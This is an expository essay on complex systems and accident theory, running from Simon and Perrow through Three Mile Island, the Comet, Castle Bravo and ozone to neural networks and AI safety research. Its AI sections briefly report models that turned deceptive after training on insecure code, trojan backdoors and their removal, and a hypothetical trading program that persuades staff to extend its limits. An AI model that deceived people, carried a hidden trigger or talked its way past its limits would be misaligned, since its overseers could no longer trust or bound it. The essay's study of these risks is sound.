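Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, roughly defines a complex system as one with many parts that interact in ways that are not simple, and researchers still use this definition. Even someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily infer how the whole will behave. Simon treats this as a practical difficulty and does not suggest that the whole contains anything beyond its parts and their interactions. A system can therefore become less complex, for practical purposes, when someone finds a better way to calculate its behaviour.

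Neither size nor randomness alone makes a system complex. A litre of air contains more than ten billion trillion molecules, but a school pupil can calculate its pressure because the effects of individual collisions average out. Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, but 10,000 tosses will produce between 4,900 and 5,100 heads about 95% of the time.

*Chaos* can occur even in a system with a single variable. One example is the rule that replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*), applied repeatedly. The rule involves no chance, but a small difference between two starting numbers doubles at each step on average. If they differ by one part in a million, the two sequences no longer resemble each other after about 20 steps. Measuring the starting number to one more decimal place extends the forecast by only three or four steps. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found the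 same sensitivity in a simplified model of the weather, which he published in 1963.

An analyst of a complex system has to deal with the many ways its parts can affect each other, even if the system is not large, random or chaotic.

### Counting the interactions

A system with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If each component can be working or broken, the system has 2ⁿ possible states.

| Components | Pairs | Sets of four | Joint states |
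|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 210 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 3.9 million | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 41 billion | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

In a system of 100 components, a team that checked one combination a minute, day and night, would need three and a half days to check every pair and seven and a half years to check every set of four. If each component can be either working or failed, a computer checking a billion states of the whole system per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

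These counts can exaggerate the difficulty of prediction. A hundred lamps in a hundred houses also have 1.3 × 10³⁰ joint states, but anyone can predict each lamp from its own switch. Simon makes the same point with a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, he can solve the dials one at a time and needs about 500, even though the number of combinations is the same.

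### When parts can be studied alone

Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior, so an analyst studying one subsystem can ignore the details inside the others.

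His example is a well-insulated building. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose temperature differences between cubicles in a room halve every hour, while differences between rooms halve every four days. After eight hours, the differences within each room have fallen to 0.4% of their original size, but 94% of the difference between rooms remains. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the temperature of the whole building.

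A fault tree relies on a similar separation. The analyst gives each valve and gauge its own failure rate, assuming that events elsewhere in the plant hardly affect it. This assumption failed in the model of the chlorine tank because parts that the analyst had treated as separate shared an electricity supply.

Simon expected nearly decomposable systems to be common because things made of stable units should appear sooner than others and outnumber them. He imagined two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and have a 1% chance of being interrupted each time they add a part. The first assembles stable units of ten parts and then combines them, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. The second has to start again after each interruption, and takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Simon thought the argument explained why living things consist of cells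 and organs, though he did not take the figure of 4,000 literally.

The argument is less convincing for industrial plants, because their owners have good reasons to add links between units. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* mentions chemical plants that use waste heat from one stage of a process to warm another. The link saves fuel, but a fault in either stage can upset both. Distance doesn't guarantee separation either. Simon noted that telephone wires allow strong interactions between things that are far apart.

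Even a weak link between parts of a system can matter if effects are out of proportion to their causes. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that Simon did not consider this problem in his 1962 paper. A little heat leaking through a wall barely warms the next room, but if that room contains a chemical just below the temperature at which it decomposes, the same heat could start an explosion.

Simulating the whole system in detail only partly avoids these problems. Ale and Slater warn that the closer a model comes to the real system, the harder it becomes to understand. A simulation can still be useful because it runs faster than real time, so rare failures may appear in it before they happen in the plant. But its users may be unable to trace their causes, and it can only include interactions that its builders knew about or that follow from what they put in.

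### Patterns instead of events

In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a theory of a complex system can predict what kind of pattern will appear but not the particular events. For example, biologists can't work out from the theory of natural selection which species will evolve next. The theory still has content, because it rules out some events, such as a horse giving birth to a foal with wings.

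Predictions of patterns are harder to prove wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred theories that a few observations could refute. According to *Hayek’s The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint of the essay, Hayek was willing to give up some of this testability to gain understanding. The introduction also argues that researchers can often turn a pattern into a precise test. In the rule 4*x*(1 − *x*), for example, replacing the 4 with a small enough number makes the sequence settle down. Mathematicians have calculated that chaos first appears when this number reaches about 3.57. Anyone can check this on a computer, even though nobody can forecast a chaotic sequence far ahead from a measured starting point.

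*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* distinguishes two obstacles to prediction in Hayek's account. An analyst may have a good theory but lack the data to apply it, or the theory may leave out so much that even complete data would not be enough. These obstacles closely match the problems of doubtful inputs and doubtful models in risk analysis. Collecting more data reduces only the first.

Hayek's claim is persuasive about economies and ecosystems, but it poses a problem for anyone who has to license a particular plant. The best-known theory of accidents in complex technologies predicts that plants of a certain kind will have accidents, but not how often, so a regulator cannot compare its prediction with a limit on risk.

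### Three Mile Island, step by step

Perrow argued in *Normal accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in technologies that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In a system with *interactive complexity*, failures can combine in ways that the designers did not anticipate and the operators cannot understand at the time. Typical causes are parts that serve several purposes, feedback loops, and instruments that take only indirect measurements. In a system with *tight coupling*, parts are connected so directly that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Operators cannot pause the process, its steps have to happen in a fixed order, and there are few spare resources or alternative methods.

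A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. Perrow regards a dam as tightly coupled but simple, because a breach spreads quickly and is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments affect each other in unexpected ways, but someone can cover for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Perrow places nuclear plants near the extreme on both scales. He based the theory on the Three Mile Island accident, after writing a paper about it for the presidential commission.

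The Three Mile Island accident began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators remove heat from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed after maintenance, and the operators took eight minutes to discover this. Meanwhile, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A control room indicator suggested that the valve had closed, because it showed only the electrical command sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

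Cooling water was now escaping through the valve as steam. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor vessel had no gauge to show whether water covered the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied instead on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that was connected to the cooling system and had the relief valve at its top. As the pressure dropped, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The level there rose even though the reactor was losing water.

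The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also turned off the main coolant pumps when the pumps began to vibrate. The core overheated, and about half of it melted. Perrow thinks the whole core could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was wrong. The containment held. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received about 0.01 mSv on average, an eighth of the dose from a transatlantic flight.

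Perrow counts four failures in the Three Mile Island accident: the feedwater pumps, the closed emergency valves, the relief valve and its indicator. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. In a plant with 1,000 components, these four would be one of 41 billion possible sets of four, although a good analyst could recognize that a stuck relief valve was dangerous without examining every set.

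The accident illustrates interactive complexity well, because the leak changed what the pressuriser's gauge meant. It is a less clear example of tight coupling, because the operators could have stopped the leak at any time in those two hours by closing another valve in the same pipe. But the fuel in a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, so they could not halt the process while they thought about it, and they had too little time to correct their mistaken idea of what was happening.

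### What "inevitable" leaves out

*Perrow's 'System Accidents'* objects that complexity and coupling cannot cause an accident by themselves. Something also has to fail, and how often that happens depends on maintenance, training and design. Perrow himself says that such accidents are rare, and that he calls them "normal" because they are inherent in the system.

Any event with a constant chance of happening is inevitable if one waits long enough, so calling an accident inevitable does not help much with a decision. A reactor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a core melt each year has a 0.4% chance of a melt over 40 years. A fleet of 400 such reactors has about an 80% chance of at least one melt in the same period. Perrow's argument about nuclear power depends on how frequent and how severe the accidents would be, and his theory does not predict either.

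The theory also covers fewer disasters than people often assume. Perrow does not count Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because in each case designers, managers or workers made large and avoidable mistakes. After Bhopal he added that catastrophes are rare partly because so many conditions have to coincide, such as the wind direction and a population with no warning. The US government calculated that 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years could have caused a disaster like Bhopal. If that is right, luck was a large part of the reason there were so few catastrophes.

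### Can good organisations cope?

Perrow thought systems that were both complex and tightly coupled needed two incompatible styles of management. Tight coupling requires central control, because staff have to respond quickly and in a fixed way. But only the people close to the equipment can make sense of the unexpected faults that complexity produces, so control also has to be decentralised.

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, looked for organisations that had solved this problem. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. On a carrier, officers give orders by rank in routine work, but when many aircraft are landing, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decisions. Even a junior sailor who sees something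 wrong on the deck can stop a landing. Carrier crews thus switched between central and decentralised control, which Perrow had considered difficult and perhaps impossible.

The psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with Roberts, emphasised that members of such organisations treat small errors as signs of larger problems and are reluctant to accept simple explanations. In one case, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. The ship had its airborne planes land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman's commander praised him in front of the crew.

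This research shows that organisation makes a large difference, but it is weaker evidence against Perrow. The researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell how many others failed despite the same habits. Carrier crews also practise landings thousands of times, and a pilot who misses can usually fly round and try again. Perrow notes that air traffic control was more tightly coupled before new rules on routes and aircraft separation created some slack. Its good record could therefore owe as much to a simpler system as to a careful organisation.

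Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had exploded by accident, which seemed to favour the high-reliability view. But he found a long series of near misses, many of them during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. One night a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as an order to launch. Pilots were preparing to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

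Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. He also found that the organisations often failed to learn from accidents, because an honest account would have embarrassed the people responsible for safety. The Volk Field incident is more ambiguous. The alarm system failed through an interaction that nobody had foreseen, but a person noticed the mistake in time, as La Porte and his colleagues would hope. The failures to learn are harder for their theory to explain, because it depends on organisations finding out what went wrong. *Accidents, Normal* also reports that Sagan found against high-reliability theory, but its author, Perrow, was a party to the dispute.

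### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who ran the software experiment with John Knight, objects to both theories. She argues that many supposedly unpredictable accidents were foreseeable, and that reliability and safety are different things. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, most likely because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as the landing and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs, sensors and software had all worked as designed, so more reliable parts would not have helped.

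Three Mile Island supports her claim about foresight. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so no damage followed. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos asking for clearer instructions to operators, but the company had not sent them before the 1979 accident. Judge and colleagues call information that exists but never reaches the decision-maker an "unknown known". They cite the Japanese parliament's inquiry into Fukushima, which concluded that people could and should have foreseen that accident.

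Hindsight makes this point easy to exaggerate. After an accident, investigators find the memo that predicted it, but they seldom count the memos that predicted accidents that never happened. Perrow similarly criticizes investigators who blame an accident on two conditions without checking how many other plants had both and ran safely. Still, a near-identical event 18 months earlier was an unusually strong warning, and the manufacturer probably should have acted on it.

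Ale and Slater summarise Leveson's alternative as a move from preventing errors to enforcing constraints on how components behave and interact. For a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, an obvious constraint is that water must always cover the core. An engineer who starts from that requirement will ask how the operators would know if the core was uncovered, and will find that the vessel has no water-level gauge. She can discover this without examining any of the 41 billion sets of four failures, which is a strong argument for the method. But engineers can enforce a constraint only if they know which conditions are dangerous, can measure them, and can act in time.

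### Neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called *weights*. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of them or more. In training, a computer repeatedly makes tiny changes to the weights so that the model gets better at a task such as predicting the next word. Engineers choose the task, the data and the general structure, but nobody chooses what any particular weight does. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as "grown".

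These models fit Simon's definition unusually well. Developers can read every weight and repeat every calculation, so they completely know the parts and the laws of their interaction. They still cannot work out what a model will do in a new situation without running it.

It is less clear whether a trained network is nearly decomposable. *Interpretability* researchers try to find out by looking for meaningful parts inside it. Single artificial neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to one concept, such as a city or a type of coding error. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which one of the company's Claude models chose a rhyme in advance and did mental arithmetic. They said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later that year, Touzet and colleagues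 judged that the results of interpretability research were still limited. Such work can explain some behaviour and reveal some problems, but it does not give developers a complete list of what a large model might do.

Other experiments suggest strong links between behaviors that a designer would expect to be separate. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, cite research in which models that produce insecure computer code also tended to give malicious advice and behave deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. A developer who checked only the code would have missed this behavior.

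*Scaling laws* are a much more successful kind of prediction. They relate a model's size, training data and training computing power to its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In an early version from 2020, each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the loss by about 11%. OpenAI used the same approach to predict the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Developers can forecast this overall measure accurately without knowing which abilities the model will gain, which is the kind of prediction Hayek described.

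Kolt and colleagues emphasise how surprising these abilities can be. In 2020 GPT-3 proved able to learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although its structure resembled that of earlier models. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions of which earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to be too hard for AI for at least several years. Later models have scored far higher than o3.

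Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that jumps like these can result from the way researchers score a test. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model has to get all of them right. If its accuracy on each step rises steadily from 80% to 90% to 99%, its success on the whole problem rises from 11% to 35% to 90%. Someone who measured single steps would have seen the improvement coming. Finer measurements are therefore useful, but they help only with abilities that someone has thought to test, and they do not show what people will do with those abilities.

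People's reactions complicate prediction further, because a model can change the thing it predicts. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that forecast house prices. Buyers and sellers use the forecasts to set prices, and those prices go into the next forecast.

In Perrow's terms, training makes the model complex, but its users largely decide how tightly coupled it is. A lawyer who reads a chatbot's draft can correct a mistake before it reaches the court. If a company lets the same model send payments or control a water treatment plant, a mistake may take effect before anyone sees it.

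### What stays predictable

An engineer who can't predict how a system will behave may still know the limits of what it can do. A tank that holds 20 tonnes of chlorine cannot release 21, whatever sequence of failures empties it. A trading program with £1 million in its account and no way to borrow cannot lose £2 million. Engineers can rely on such limits without listing every way the system might fail, as long as nothing can get around them. If the program can persuade an employee to add money to the account, it could lose more than £1 million.

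Averages are also predictable if there are many cases and they are mostly independent. If a million drivers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a crash this year, about 100 will die, and the total will usually be between 80 and 120. If all the cars instead run the same software, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that kills 10,000 people, the average is still 100 deaths a year, but in most years nobody dies, and people can learn little about the danger from a long quiet period. Kolt and colleagues warn that failures in AI products built on the same underlying model may be linked in this way.

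Engineers can also make a system simpler. Perrow says most systems that began complex and tightly coupled have become less so over time. He considers the jet engine simpler than the piston engine it replaced. Ale and Slater add that ordinary barriers can protect even a complex system.

Making a system simpler often makes it less efficient or less useful. Perrow reports that Canada's CANDU reactors are said to be safer and more forgiving than American ones, but much less efficient. A plant that does not reuse its waste heat burns more fuel, and a runway with longer gaps between landings handles fewer aircraft. Nobody yet knows how to simplify the inside of a large neural network without losing much of its usefulness. Developers have more control over the network's surroundings, such as which systems it can reach, how quickly its actions take effect, and whether a person has to approve them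 first.

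## The argument for local trial and observation over theory

Engineers who cannot predict how a complex system will fail can still use it on a small scale, watch what happens and correct what goes wrong. Several influential writers on politics and risk have argued that people usually learn more this way than by trying to work everything out beforehand. Their conclusion depends on separate claims, some of which are true much more often than others.

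### The argument step by step

A *localised trial* is a use limited in scale, place or time, so that an error is observable and its harm bounded. A hospital that gives a new drug to 50 patients and monitors them is running one. The argument for relying on such trials goes like this:

1. Nobody can list in advance every way in which a complex system may fail.
2. Using the system reveals failures that nobody listed.
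3. A localised trial keeps each error cheap.
4. The people running the trial quickly notice that something is wrong, and can tell what caused it.
5. What they learn also applies to the next trial.
6. Therefore decisions about complex systems should rest mainly on observed trials, with theory in support.

In practice, the conclusion means extending a technology only as far as trials justify, and trusting a trial over a calculation when they disagree. Theory is still useful for choosing trials and explaining their results.

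Trials can work without an estimate of the risk. Suppose a new device has an unknown fault that injures someone once in every 1,000 uses. If a million people use it once before the maker can react, about 1,000 of them get hurt. If the maker releases it gradually and stops at the first injury, only one person gets hurt. That would still be true if the fault injured someone once in 100 uses or once in 100,000. When the maker stops at the first failure, the total harm depends on how bad that failure is.

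This works only if the maker notices quickly. If people use the device another 50,000 times between the first injury and the decision to stop, the same fault injures 51 people. If a single failure could kill a million people, stopping after the first one would not prevent those deaths.

### Popper and Lindblom

The argument began in politics. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper opposed attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint and recommended *piecemeal social engineering* instead. In a passage quoted by Econlib, an economics website, he describes a reformer who knows how little he knows, moves step by step, and compares expected results with actual ones. Popper also warned against reforms so large that nobody can disentangle causes and effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he wanted institutions to adopt the critical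 spirit of science and expected social progress to follow.

This advice is hard to apply in politics. If unemployment falls after a reform, it might have fallen anyway, and voters who disliked the reform will argue that it would have. An engineer can often run the old and new versions of a machine side by side, so Popper's method may suit technology better than politics, the subject he wrote about.

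Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, made a similar argument about public administration. He imagined an official responsible for inflation policy. To do the job thoroughly, she would rank every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings. She would then list every possible policy, from strict central control to a completely free market, and use theory to find the one that achieved the most value. Lindblom thought this was feasible only for very simple problems. Most officials instead compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. According to the University of Utah's teaching notes, *Muddling Through*, they also work out their objectives while comparing policies, rather than beforehand.

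An official who takes small steps knows roughly what similar steps did in the past. She can check one prediction before she makes the next, and she can often reverse a mistake. She also needs less theory, because she only has to predict how the effects of two similar policies will differ.

But some changes can't be made in small steps. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, the whole country had to switch on the same morning, because a trial in one town would have been more dangerous than the full change.

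### Wildavsky against "trial without error"

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, applied the argument to dangerous technologies. On 1 April 1979, four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, he wrote a letter defending his earlier article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argues against the rule that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error.

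Wildavsky starts by claiming that there is no learning without error. Scientists learn by rejecting hypotheses, and voters improve their government by voting out bad politicians. People who must know how something will turn out before they do it can't do anything new, and he is certain that the steam engine would have failed that requirement. He quotes Herbert Simon, who accepted that learning from experience is costly but said that anticipating it through research is also costly, and often much less reliable.

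Wildavsky also argues that the rule makes technology more dangerous. First models are rarely reliable, and they become safer as users find the faults and makers correct them. With fewer trials, more faults remain uncorrected, and if a first generation is never built, makers can't learn from it when they design a second.

Like Clark, Wildavsky objects to demanding proof that a technology is safe, and he adds that rejecting a technology also has risks. He would compare nuclear power with the energy sources people could realistically use instead. He notes that more expensive energy harms poor people's health as well as their incomes.

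Wildavsky's most original point is that preventing predicted accidents can make unpredicted ones more likely to be catastrophic. He distinguishes *anticipation*, preventing predicted dangers, from *resilience*, the capacity to recover from unpredicted ones. If regulators demand protection against every conceivable danger, small producers can't afford it, and a few large organisations with uniform methods take over. Predicted accidents then become rarer, but when an unpredicted one happens, everyone has the same weakness and nobody has resources to spare. Wildavsky therefore wanted a variety of energy sources. He would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry, and he thought solar power worth developing.

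Finally, he rejects the advice to be conservative when in doubt. A risk assessment already gives more weight to worse outcomes, so adding caution at the end counts the same fear twice. His argument is right if the assessment is complete. But Hansson defended lifeboats on an "unsinkable" ship because the calculation itself might be wrong. An assessment doesn't normally include that possibility, so extra caution to cover it is not double counting.

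Wildavsky developed these ideas in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes his description of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind". The alternative, according to Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, is to let very large numbers of people make small forays into the unknown, so that dangers become apparent before society commits to a response. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes act in advance to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually better.

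Katzman (1988), in *Book Reviews*, agreed with most of Wildavsky's book but questioned one of its main premises, that richer societies are safer. He accepted that this held over the long run of history but found it less reliable among rich societies, since people in relatively poor Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. If more wealth no longer adds much safety, slowing a risky technology causes fewer deaths than Wildavsky supposed. Katzman also pointed out that risk managers routinely combine anticipation and resilience, and he thought anticipation worked well for familiar technologies whose failures were not catastrophic.

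Few regulators have demanded a guarantee against error. Britain's HSE, for example, publishes risk limits above zero. Wildavsky did have opponents, such as the economist David Pearce, who wanted to keep technologies out of use until somebody had solved the problems they would create. But even if regulators shouldn't demand certainty, they still have to decide how much testing and analysis to require. Wildavsky says this is a matter of balance, but his letter gives no rule for striking it.

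### The Comet

People discover some failures through use, as they did with the Comet jet airliner. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets. Investigators had little wreckage to study, and suspected an engine fire among other causes. The manufacturer, de Havilland, made about 60 modifications, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

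Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a complete Comet cabin in a tank of water and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate each flight's change in pressure. Water was safer than air, because a burst would release little energy and leave the cabin intact for study. The aircraft had already made more than 1,200 flights. After about 1,800 simulated ones, the cabin split from the corner of an opening in its side. Wreckage that the Royal Navy raised from the sea off Elba had a similar crack.

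Both parts of this investigation support the argument for trials. Flights revealed the fault, and the tank test located it within weeks without endangering anyone. Other manufacturers could use the lesson, because their jets would also have pressurised metal cabins.

The second crash, however, shows how much depends on identifying the right cause. After the first crash, engineers knew that something was wrong but not what it was, so they corrected the wrong things. Another Comet had already broken up near Calcutta in May 1953, and the inquiry had blamed a violent storm.

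De Havilland had also tested the cabin, but drew the wrong conclusion. The company trusted tests of large sections more than calculations of the stress around the windows. One section survived about 18,000 changes of pressure, but the aircraft lost off Elba had made fewer than 1,300 flights. Engineers later found that the section lasted so long because De Havilland had previously loaded it to twice its working pressure to prove its strength. This stretched the metal slightly at the window corners, and when the pressure fell, the surrounding metal compressed it. Cracks grow much more slowly in compressed metal, so the section had become unusually resistant to fatigue. The company had observed the result correctly, but without a theory of fatigue in overloaded metal it couldn't see that the result didn't apply to ordinary Comets.

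### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

The physicists had to calculate the answer to his question because no localised trial could have provided it. If the reaction needed a certain temperature to spread, they could have learned nothing about a larger explosion from a smaller one, and an explosion just above the threshold would have killed everyone.

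Physicists could assess whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere without predicting the explosion in detail. A fire in the air could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a report completed in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They lacked measurements of how readily nitrogen fused at the temperatures involved, so they assumed a high rate. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered.

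Even when nobody can list every possible failure, it is sometimes possible to rule out a particular one. Physicists could not have listed everything that might go wrong with an atomic bomb, but they could name one disaster and give strong reasons to rule it out. They could do this because the question was simpler than most questions about complex systems. It required comparing only two quantities, and they could err on the safe side with both.

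The physicists were not certain either. In the 1946 report, they acknowledged that a more complicated form of burning might be possible, and they called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The first test had already gone ahead in July 1945, based on a calculation they would have liked to check.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons of TNT, but it produced 15. They knew that the lithium-6 in the fuel would react, but they treated the rest, which was mostly lithium-7, as inert. Fast neutrons split lithium-7 and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers had left this reaction out of their model, so more precise inputs would not have corrected the estimate.

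The test partly fits the argument for trials, because it revealed a failure that nobody had listed and whose importance weapon designers immediately understood. But it did not keep the harm from the error small. Radioactive fallout reached more than 200 people on nearby islands and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was outside the official danger zone. One of the crew died that September.

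The planners had tried to limit the harm by choosing a remote site and closing the sea around it. But they decided how much sea to close partly from the expected yield, so the mistake about the yield also affected the precautions. The wind also carried fallout towards the islands. A trial is localised only if the harm stays contained even when the theory is wrong. A laboratory measurement of how lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons could in principle have exposed the mistake at almost no risk, because the small quantity of material would have limited any harm.

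The lesson about lithium-7 was useful for other bombs with the same fuel, but it did not make designers good at predicting yields in general. In April they tested Koon, which had a different design. They expected a yield of about a megaton and got about a tenth of that, for an unrelated reason.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares this mistake with the calculation about the atmosphere, noting that physicists got one of their two major fusion calculations right and the other wrong. Two cases are too few to give an error rate, and Ord doesn't claim they do. The comparison is also uneven, because the earlier calculation only had to show, under pessimistic assumptions, that one quantity was larger than another, while the Bravo team needed the actual yield. Still, an omitted reaction could have spoiled either calculation, and nobody could have learned from an error in the earlier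 one.

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as a safer substitute for the poisonous gases in refrigerators. They don't burn and are hardly toxic, and decades of use in homes seemed to confirm that they were harmless. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs destroy ozone in the stratosphere, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

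The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone due to CFCs. Estimates of the damage kept changing as chemists measured reaction rates and revised their models. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual worldwide loss of ozone at about 16% if emissions continued, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on the icy clouds that form in the very cold air above Antarctica. Chemists proposed these reactions in 1986, and in 1987 researchers flew instruments into the ozone hole and found that ozone was low where reactive chlorine was high.

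This case supports both trial and theory. The ozone hole was a failure that nobody had listed, and scientists found it by measuring ozone while the calculations were becoming more reassuring. But Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemical and roughly the right mechanism 11 years earlier. Without their work, scientists would have taken longer to find the cause of the hole, and countries would have released more CFCs in the meantime.

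As a trial, the use of CFCs failed almost every condition in the argument. Winds spread the gases around the world, so the trial was not localised. Feedback took over 50 years. Correcting the error is also slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit them and later to phase them out, but scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover until around 2066. In his 1988 review, Katzman named CFCs as one of the technologies that a pessimist could say it was too early to judge.

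### Knowing what to measure

Defenders of theory reply that people can't learn from a trial unless they know what to look for. Popper's own description of the careful reformer supports them, since the reformer has to expect a result before he can compare it with what happened.

The history of ozone research contains two examples. In the early 1970s James Lovelock sailed from Britain towards Antarctica with a detector he had invented, and found CFCs in the air all along the route. In 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that the gases posed no conceivable hazard. Their measurements were excellent, but they had no theory that connected the gases with ozone. Later, a NASA satellite measured the Antarctic ozone hole before British scientists announced it. The software marked very low readings as probable errors because nobody expected real values that low, and NASA scientists were still checking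 them when the British paper appeared.

The station at Halley Bay, however, had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. Its scientists needed enough theory to think ozone was worth recording, but they did not need to predict the hole or know what might cause it. Routinely measuring many things, including some nobody considers dangerous, can therefore reduce the dependence on theory. Observers can't measure everything, but they can save data and samples for questions nobody has asked yet.

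Inventors have also managed for long periods without an adequate theory. Steam engines were in use for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first good theory of their efficiency in 1824, though many boilers exploded in that time. *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) describes the worry that systems are more likely to do harm if nobody understands their mechanisms. It gives drug development as a counterexample, because chemists seem to find many drugs by trial and error. Clark adds that many drugs have proved most valuable for uses their developers never had in mind, so no risk-benefit assessment before release could have included those uses.

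An observation means little without some theory to interpret it, as de Havilland's test of the Comet cabin shows. But a rough theory is often enough to begin a trial, which can then improve the theory. People need the most theory when they apply a result beyond the conditions that produced it, such as from a test section to an aircraft or from a small system to a large one.

### Empirical and abstract research on AI safety

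AI safety researchers disagree about much the same question. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue for observation. They recommend working on *microcosms*, simple problems in current systems that resemble harder problems they expect in later ones. Researchers can measure progress on such a problem and quickly discard ideas that don't work.

One example is the removal of *trojans*, hidden behaviours that appear only when a neural network receives a secret trigger. A method called Neural Cleanse searches for inputs that could act as the trigger. The triggers researchers recovered this way did not look like the originals but were still good enough to remove the hidden behaviour. People tend to learn that such an imperfect answer is sufficient by trying it rather than by reasoning.

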